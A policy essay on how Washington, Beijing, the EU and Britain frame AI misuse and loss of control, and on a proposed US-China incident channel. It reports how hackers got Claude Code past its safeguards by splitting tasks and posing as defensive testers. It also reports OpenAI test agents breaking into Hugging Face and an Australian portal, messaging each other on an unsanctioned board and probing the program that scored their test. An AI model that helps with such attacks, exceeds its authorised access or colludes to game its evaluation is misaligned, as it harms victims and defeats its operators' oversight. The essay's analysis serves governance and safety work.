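# Can states agree on AI misuse and loss of control when each sees the threat through its own politics?

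## The two risks and how governments describe them at home

Governments that make policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to name two large dangers: that people will use AI to do serious harm, and that AI systems will act outside human control. At a summit in England in November 2023, the European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names both. Since then, the EU has addressed both dangers in law, officials in Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss them directly, and AI companies have had to report real cases. No agreement yet requires the leading AI powers to handle either danger in the same way.

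The discussion centres on frontier models, the most generally capable models at a given time, and on frontier developers, the small group of mostly American and Chinese companies that train them. Whether states and developers can agree depends partly on technical matters, such as whether one side can check what the other does in its data centres, and partly on what each government has already told its own people. A finance ministry, an internet regulator and a product-safety office will look for different things in the same AI system, and each will favour the remedies it already uses.

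### Misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause serious harm. Officials usually have cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind. Concern about biological weapons still rests mostly on tests of what models know and can explain. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described a detailed case of misuse for cyberattacks in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

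Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September of that year. It concluded, with what it called high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and by telling Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, harvested passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. Claude's errors slowed the hackers down,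 because it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret.

All of this comes from one company writing about its own product. Security researchers complained at the time that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that would let outsiders check the story, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure deserves some caution. More important here is that a group in one country used a model from a second country against victims in several others. The developer could end the campaign by closing the accounts because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done so if the hackers had used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

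Governments find it easiest to agree about misuse by non-state actors, meaning criminal, terrorist and other groups that do not act for a government. When the United States and China announced in May 2026 that they would hold talks on AI, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as their shared worry. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also lists biosecurity and the arming of terrorist groups among the problems that no country can handle alone. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, he proposes that the two rivals think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". But a pact against terrorist use of AI would not cover the hackers in Anthropic's account, because they worked for a state, and for one of the two states whose signatures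 the pact would need.

### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Most discussion of it was hypothetical until July 2026, when officials had a case they could point to.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers worldwide use to share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from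 one another, had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the program that scored the test worked.

Under the definition, this was a short and recoverable loss of control. The agents plainly went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and OpenAI could not stop them for nine days because it did not know what they had done. Once it knew, it acted, so the incident was far from the scenario of a system that resists every attempt to switch it off. It does show that a hostile purpose is unnecessary, since Hugging Face was attacked even though no person wanted that.

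Such a failure can also cross borders. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* mentions that OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Australia had no say in how an American company ran its systems, yet it had to deal with the intrusion. Some Chinese writers expect the damage to spread between fields as well as between countries. In an article summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, they warn that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social emergencies, and argue that only China and the United States have the means to bring other countries into a working system of rules. That last claim is flattering to both governments, but the Australian case shows that countries without frontier developers can also be harmed.

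Misuse and loss of control are also harder for a victim to tell apart than their definitions suggest, at least at first. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding about its own agents. If a government suffered a similar attack when relations were already tense, it might well spend those days suspecting a foreign intelligence service. This difficulty gives even governments that distrust each other some reason to talk.

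### One dialogue with two names

Domestic framing is the way a government describes a danger to its own public and agencies. It determines who handles the danger and which remedies are acceptable. An unusually clear example comes from Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Donald Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026.

Each government published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI. China's official account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI as the seventh of eight items. Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue*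 (2026) attributes the same eight points to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Apart from the name of the technology, the American and Chinese passages match almost word for word. Both put the next exchange in or by November and include a channel for warnings about incidents.

Three days earlier, on 22 September, Trump had announced that his administration would say "super intelligence" in official communications because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Specialists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and many of them mean it as a warning. Trump applies it to all AI and means it as a compliment. The White House then claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from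 AI* points out that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. The Foreign Ministry kept using "AI" and replied, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

The difference has caused no problems so far, because each side could accept the same working sentence and describe it at home in its own terms. That was easy because the sentence requires so little of them. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The difference will start to matter when officials list those incidents, because an American official who thinks first of hacked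 infrastructure would write a different list from a Chinese official who thinks first of politically dangerous content.

Something similar happened in May, when Trump visited Beijing and both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, compared the two official accounts of that meeting and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

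The two publics heard explanations of the AI talks that differed even more than the names. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In the weeks before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators had argued the opposite, that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). If people believe the other side agreed to talk because it is losing, talking seems safe but giving it anything looks foolish, so a government can easily defend a dialogue at home but will find a concession very hard to defend.

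### The United States: a race, and a cyber problem inside it

Since 2025 the White House has presented AI mainly as a contest in which the danger is falling behind another country. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by Trump that national security demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's researchers, says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

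The plan addresses misuse but gives it a subordinate place. The government's web page *AI Action Plan* lists the international part, beginning with exports of American AI to allies, resistance to Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and tighter controls on chips. Federal evaluation of national-security risks in frontier models comes near the end, followed by biosecurity. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on evaluation, in which the administration accepts that the most powerful systems may soon bring new kinds of national-security risk, including cyberattacks. This serious admission appears in a chapter about rivals, and an American official who works from the plan will naturally ask what any risk means for the competition with China.

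US policy also addresses loss of control, but in other terms. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Steptoe notes that the Action Plan nevertheless has sections on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and AI control, the study of how to keep systems within bounds. Both are topics in AI safety research. Much of the substance of that field stayed in US policy because officials could present it as a national security matter.

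CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan's campaign against what the administration sees as ideological bias in AI. The White House wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove other subjects, namely misinformation, climate change and diversity, from its framework for managing AI risk, though CSET notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. A government that has taken this position at home will have trouble signing an international text that lists false or harmful content among the dangers of AI, yet China's regulators put such content first.

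Nearly a year after the plan, the administration moved some way from its hands-off approach. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening lines he attributes American leadership to talent and to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order's operative provisions deal with hacking. Agencies must prioritise the cyber defence of military, intelligence and civilian federal systems, according to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build a classified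 test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The administration fought over the word "voluntary". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, explains that the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to a model before its release, and that it expressly disclaims any licensing, preclearance or permit system. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, puts the period for government review at 30 days. She also reports that Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures. Opposition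 at home had narrowed the order before any foreign government was involved.

The order fits misuse better than loss of control. Its threshold depends on how well a model can hack, so a model that often exceeds its instructions but hacks poorly would fall below it. Access before release also would not by itself have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test the developer was running.

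The choice of agencies has also carried over into diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department shares responsibility for the cyber test, led the September talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, which covered trade and rare earths as well as AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, quote an official who calls Bessent and the trade representative "the point guys on China". Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States remained the leader in AI and was open to discussions on avoiding "shared risks", covering both open-weight and closed models. By then the administration had flatly rejected AI companies' appeals to slow development, arguing that China would not wait.

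The US government kept to this position through the autumn. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", said that some bad elements needed careful management, and opposed any form of "globalist regulation". A day later Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, and he defended new limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent treated the shared rule on human involvement and the campaign to keep China behind as parts of one policy, and saw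 misuse largely as something that Chinese models make possible.

### China: content, development and human control

China's fullest statement on the two risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. TC260, which drafts technical standards, and the national computer emergency response centre released it. Both answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data and has more power over AI than any other Chinese regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give the closest reading in English in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They note that the framework is not binding and that experts from universities, government-linked institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it.

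It covers nearly thirty risks. Concern about politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer expect it to remain the top priority. The second version pays more attention to larger dangers. The drafters warn that extremists and terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in particular through systems that look up documents while they answer. Among other measures, they propose keeping sensitive material out of the training data, but that alone would do little against a system that finds the material later.

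That warning describes the spread of weapons knowledge as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". An American or European official would call the same danger misuse and reserve "loss of control" for a system that escapes its operators. Two delegations could therefore agree to work on loss of control and discover later that they had meant different things.

The framework also covers loss of control in the narrower sense. The first principle in its appendix is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation, and that in extreme situations operators should have "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology cited by Sheehan and Singer of Carnegie, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important additions. Sheehan and Singer note that for the Chinese Communist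 Party, a system outside human control is also outside the party's control, a point foreign readers could easily miss. "Human control" therefore has a political meaning in Beijing that it lacks in Washington, although a circuit breaker would satisfy both governments.

The drafters acknowledge, for the first time in an authoritative Chinese document, that flaws in an open-weight model can pass into everything that others build on it, and that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They propose stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A few weeks earlier, China's cabinet, the State Council, had published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through the whole economy that includes a flourishing open-source ecosystem among its explicit aims. A general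 limit on releasing model weights would conflict with that plan, which helps explain why the CAC's experts did not propose one.

Sheehan and Singer, writing for Carnegie, conclude that the framework's audience is mostly domestic. The release came during China's own Cybersecurity Week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. The first version led within four months to a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second version TC260 was already recruiting participants to write a standard for grading AI risks. There is some evidence of a diplomatic purpose, since the CAC's bodies issued an official English translation and present the first version as a contribution to consensus among governments. Sheehan and Singer's case is still persuasive, and it suggests that Chinese officials mean what they wrote about catastrophe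 and were not just saying it for foreign readers. That is encouraging for anyone hoping for an agreement, but it also means that the officials wrote for their own bureaucracy and, as Sheehan and Singer say, laid no groundwork for any particular international deal.

Binding rules have followed, though mostly on other subjects. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a separate article on AI that promises support for research and computing infrastructure and calls in general terms for risk monitoring and safety supervision. Rules on services that imitate human company took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that month. Framework 2.0 had listed emotional dependence on such services as a concern, so at least one of the framework's newer concerns, a social one, became law within a year.

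In his 2026 statements, Xi names both dangers more plainly than Trump does. Over the summer he said that AI should stay "always under human control", and he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the White House on 24 September, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the abuse of AI, keep it under human control and stop guarding against each other. In Shenzhen, according to Global Times (2026), he again asked for coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control. That Chinese account does not mention the rule about military decisions that Bessent announced the next day as a major achievement. Once again, the same meeting was presented to American viewers as yielding a specific military pledge and to Chinese readers as yielding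 a general principle.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions in Shenzhen as contrasting approaches. They did differ in tone, but they differ less on remedies, because Beijing does not want a slowdown either. When American AI companies called for one in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry pushed back and warned against "fear-mongering". A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had judged that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in rhetoric and in practice. Neither government has offered to hold back, and each has told its public that the other wants to hold it back.

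### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union approaches the same dangers through single-market law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, rests mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for goods and services, and one of its stated purposes is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's central term for frontier models is "systemic risk", defined as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

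Both dangers fit that definition. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written for it by independent experts, under which developers who sign must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control in terms of whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which most engineers in California or Hangzhou would accept. It includes manipulation because the EU also considers how a model affects the person talking to it.

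The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the problem and has the powers of a product regulator. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model, impose fines and, in serious cases, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market or recall it. A recall can stop a service that runs on the developer's servers, but it doesn't remove copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. A larger gap is that the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Office can therefore question a company about loss of control in a chatbot, but it has no authority over how an army or intelligence service uses the same technology, so it is poorly placed to discuss Chinese hackers with a US Treasury secretary.

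Britain has shifted its emphasis from safety to security. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works with the defence laboratories, the national cyber centre and the Home Office. It also studies loss of control and pays outside researchers to do so. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, because no British statute requires them to. This voluntary arrangement resembles the American order of June 2026, but without the language of a race.

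| | What officials fear most | Who owns the problem | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losing the lead to China; cyberattack; weapons misuse | Treasury, National Security Agency and cybersecurity agency; CAISI for standards and evaluation | Compulsory licensing, global regulation, a slowdown |
| China | Politically harmful content; weapons knowledge in the wrong hands; AI outside human and party control | Cyberspace Administration of China and its standards bodies | A slowdown; so far, general limits on open-weight release |
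| European Union | Systemic risk to the market, public safety and rights | European Commission, through the AI Office | Under the AI Act, rules for purely military and national-security uses |
| United Kingdom | Weapons, cyberattack and serious crime | Science and technology department, through the AI Security Institute | So far, compulsory testing; for the institute, work on bias and speech |

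## The case for small joint measures now

Some American and Chinese researchers and officials think their governments can start working together before they agree on how to describe AI. The two governments would pick the few outcomes that would hurt both sides, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and take limited steps against those. They would leave chips and the race to lead in AI out of the discussion. Neither country would have to slow down, and neither leader would have to tell the public at home that the other side had been right.

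Most of the proposed steps are confidence-building measures, such as notifications and exchanges of data, which make misunderstandings less likely without limiting what either side can build. American and Chinese officials have been trying something like this since 2024, so the theory can now be compared with their experience.

### Choosing the shared dangers

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, would begin with misuse by non-state actors. His essay opens Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese experts. He points out that anyone with several hundred dollars can use models that outperform all but the best human programmers. He worries most about people with little training who might use them to make or modify a pathogen. American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the top models, so an understanding between the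 two governments would cover most of the supply.

Chan proposes common guidelines on what models may help with in cyber, chemical and biological work. Without them, a group that could get no help from an American model might try a Chinese one, a practice he calls "safety arbitrage". He also wants agencies and companies to tell each other about people who have tried to misuse their models, including what those people typed and what they probably intended. Finally, he proposes an emergency line for situations such as a criminal group attacking one country and making the attack look like the other's work.

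Developers could enforce such guidelines on their own servers but not on downloaded copies of open-weight models, and open-weight models dominate the Chinese market.

Three colleagues reply to Chan in the same collection. Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar, supports the proposals but doubts that anyone can separate state from non-state misuse cleanly, because models, data and people move between companies, laboratories and governments. The hackers in Anthropic's account, who worked for a state, illustrate the difficulty. Zheng Lefeng is more hopeful, and thinks this is easier than most security subjects because the two governments would be keeping dangerous tools from third parties rather than restraining each other, although a deal between two countries would still leave misusers free to look for the least regulated system elsewhere. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is the least convinced. He notes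 that laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than missile sites, and thinks such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose. He ends by urging a settlement between China and Taiwan. If he is right, the plan has a serious problem from the start, because it depends on keeping AI separate from such disputes.

A more practical worry is that a rival will learn something useful from cooperation. To limit that risk, Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, without revealing which attacks worked. They could also discuss how to run a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices make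 dangerous compounds, including how to secure the building and which harmless substances to use in place of the dangerous ones. They would keep secret the prompts that experts use to get the most help from a model.

Knight and Singer similarly consider filters and usage restrictions outside a model fit for discussion, but rule out safeguards that require access to its inner workings. This approach suits misuse better than loss of control, since much of the research on whether a model will stay within bounds involves looking inside it.

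They also ask a lot of China, which has concentrated on keeping politically sensitive material out of its models and has less capacity to test for catastrophic risks. They cite US government research in which R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard methods of getting round its controls worked 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. Those figures come from a competitor's government and concern a model released in May 2025, so they are a poor guide to the gap today. China does have some testing capacity. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

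Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a hopeful precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. His government first praised the work, then punished him, and later tightened its rules to resemble, at least on paper, those of Europe and North America. But China sacrificed very little, since no government was relying on gene-edited babies for military or economic advantage. The case shows that Beijing will adopt foreign safety norms when it gives up little by doing so.

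The think tank Strategic Foresight Group claims that agreement already extends far beyond the two rivals. It launched its report, *The Essential Convergence*, in Geneva in July 2026. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), four dangers recur in policy documents from Washington to Abu Dhabi: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The think tank suggests special rules for models that pass a compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) in training and have abilities well beyond those of their predecessors. Developers would test such models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

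The article's heading says nobody disputes the four dangers, which goes too far. The Trump administration wanted misinformation removed from the federal risk framework, so it would be unlikely to accept a clause on mass manipulation, and the article itself describes the fourth danger as the most debated. The documents behind the claim also vary widely in legal force, from laws in South Korea and the EU to a discussion draft in the US Congress, a voluntary American order and a framework that a Chinese laboratory follows by choice. Agreement is broadest on cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers Chan had already picked.

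### Which joint research is safe to share

A government can accept the list of shared dangers and still fear that joint work will strengthen its rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, turn that fear into a test. (Singer is one of the paper's many co-authors, so its agreement with the Foreign Affairs essay is not independent support.)

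They describe four ways in which cooperation can backfire. Safety research may make everybody's models more capable, as when developers began training models on human ratings of their answers, which improved both behaviour and performance. It may help one side more than the other, which matters most to the country in the lead. It may expose secrets from another field, because two countries can hardly study how AI might attack a power grid without describing the grid. And it may let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

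Bucknall and colleagues apply the test to four areas of research. They judge verification and common protocols to be the better candidates. Verification means ways for one party to check that another keeps an agreed rule.

Verification suits joint work because proving a fact about a model does not usually improve the model. A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used does not make the trained system more capable, and the parties can limit the checks to facts they have already agreed to disclose. Joint work on chips might still reveal how the chips are built, inspectors in a data centre would see its security arrangements, and a partner could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

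Protocols are written procedures, for example on how a developer should assess risk or what counts as an AI incident. They pass most easily, since the negotiators write down what both sides already know and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies could use protocols to favour their own industries, as they have done with international standards.

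Shared infrastructure is harder because a jointly owned computer cluster could be used to train a harmful model as well as to study a safe one, and a partner could tamper with it. General testing software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, carries little of this risk. Evaluations are difficult because a good tester gets the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing that are valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" in evaluations improved results so much that some developers have since built the technique into their systems. A precise test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a way to measure progress.

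Washington and Beijing share the most fear about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but joint tests for those dangers also leak the most information. Joint tests for bias or false statements would leak little, but the Trump administration does not want to run them. Knight and Singer's rule, to share the method and withhold the content, is meant to avoid this problem. It probably works for laboratory security but seems less reliable for red teams, because an expert who explains how to automate attacks on a model has already given away part of the technique.

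The test also covers only the risks of cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits for others to assess. They rank the areas by judgement rather than measurement. A protocol may score well partly because it contains little information worth stealing.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Experts outside government began talking years before officials did. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started an unofficial dialogue on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The two sides have also produced reports on terminology, which are useful because Chinese drafters use "loss of control" for the spread of weapons knowledge. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, argues that governments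 will find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an attack, and may mistake an accident for a hostile act.

The first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Knight and Singer blame mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats whose concerns included US chip controls. Zheng, in the Brookings collection, also mentions the change of government in Washington.

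Six months later, in Lima, Xi and then US President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the one understanding that everyone in this debate cites. Zheng calls it largely symbolic, and its scope is uncertain. Bucknall and colleagues take it to mean keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection, considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and reads the understanding as a principle about human control.

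Under Trump, the talks moved from nuclear launch to misuse. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors away from the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The measures the two governments put in writing in September were a dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI event.

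The channel began as an American proposal. Bessent put it to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters afterwards that he wanted a shared view of common threats, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua's account of the same talks mentioned AI-related issues but gave no details. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the American side had kept chip export controls out of the talks, although they were the issue Beijing had pressed most consistently to reopen. For Washington, leaving chips out separates safety from competition, while for Beijing it means the American controls stay in place. China accepted the channel anyway, which is some evidence that it wants one.

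Within days, both governments included the channel in their written accounts of the Washington summit, under the dialogue's two names. They signed no separate text on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is close to what Knight and Singer had asked for in April. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, but the leaders still met in Shenzhen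 on 19 November.

Little has been published about what was said at that meeting. On AI, the Chinese account reported in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) gives only Xi's general appeal for coordination and human control. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The most striking claim, that people must take part in military decisions that use AI, came from Bessent's television interview the next day. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

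Bessent also described the rule in two ways, according to The Straits Times. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human being. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Sun had suggested extending the Lima principle to other strategic weapons, but only after experts had worked out the scope in unofficial talks. Either version of Bessent's rule would reach further than Sun's proposal.

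On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). They could clearly put a principle in writing when they wanted to. Trump's remarks on AI were looser still. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, Epoch Times, 2026), and told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulation for safety. He did not say what the guardrails or the regulation would consist of.

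| Meeting | In published texts | Only in spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep rogue actors from the most powerful models |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel, and a further exchange in or by November | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese account: closer communication on AI risks, and AI under human control | Bessent: human involvement in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

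AI came up in the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, but it remains unclear from reports whether officials also met for the promised November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Beijing agrees that the military rule exists, that meeting would be an obvious occasion to write it down.

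### What a working incident channel needs

The channel is the most concrete result so far, but most of the work on it remains to be done. An incident would be worth reporting if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test and shut it down. Chan gave VOA a similar example.

The US government would first have to find out about an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. Some American states have set legal deadlines for such reports, but Trump's federal order relies on voluntary cooperation. Even under a strict duty to report, a company can report only what it knows. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until after the victim had disclosed it.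 A government would therefore also need reports from victims, and someone to compare them with the companies' reports.

Officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to pass on, which requires a trigger that both governments have accepted in advance. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the one into the Australian portal would meet Triolo's trigger once detected, but would meet Chan's only if it did serious damage. A low trigger could produce so many messages that nobody reads them closely, while a high one delays the warning until the hospital has closed. The Strategic Foresight Group's summary offers a longer list, which includes stolen model weights and failed biological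 safeguards, but neither government is likely to tell the other that its best model has been stolen.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters for the trigger, because a government has a motive to report its companies' accidents but not its own hackers' attacks. After an attack, the line would mostly carry denials, and innocent and guilty governments would send much the same message. Chan suggests strengthening the line through regular exchanges, held in quiet periods, on misuse by non-state actors. Those might help a little here too, because each side would learn how the other normally uses the line.

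Someone also has to understand the report. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. CAISI and China's national computer emergency response centre are plausible hosts. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the political talks, would be little help in interpreting server logs. The Geneva talks suffered because one side sent engineers and the other sent diplomats. For an incident that touches nuclear command systems, Sisson wants the message to reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would also need a direct route to them.

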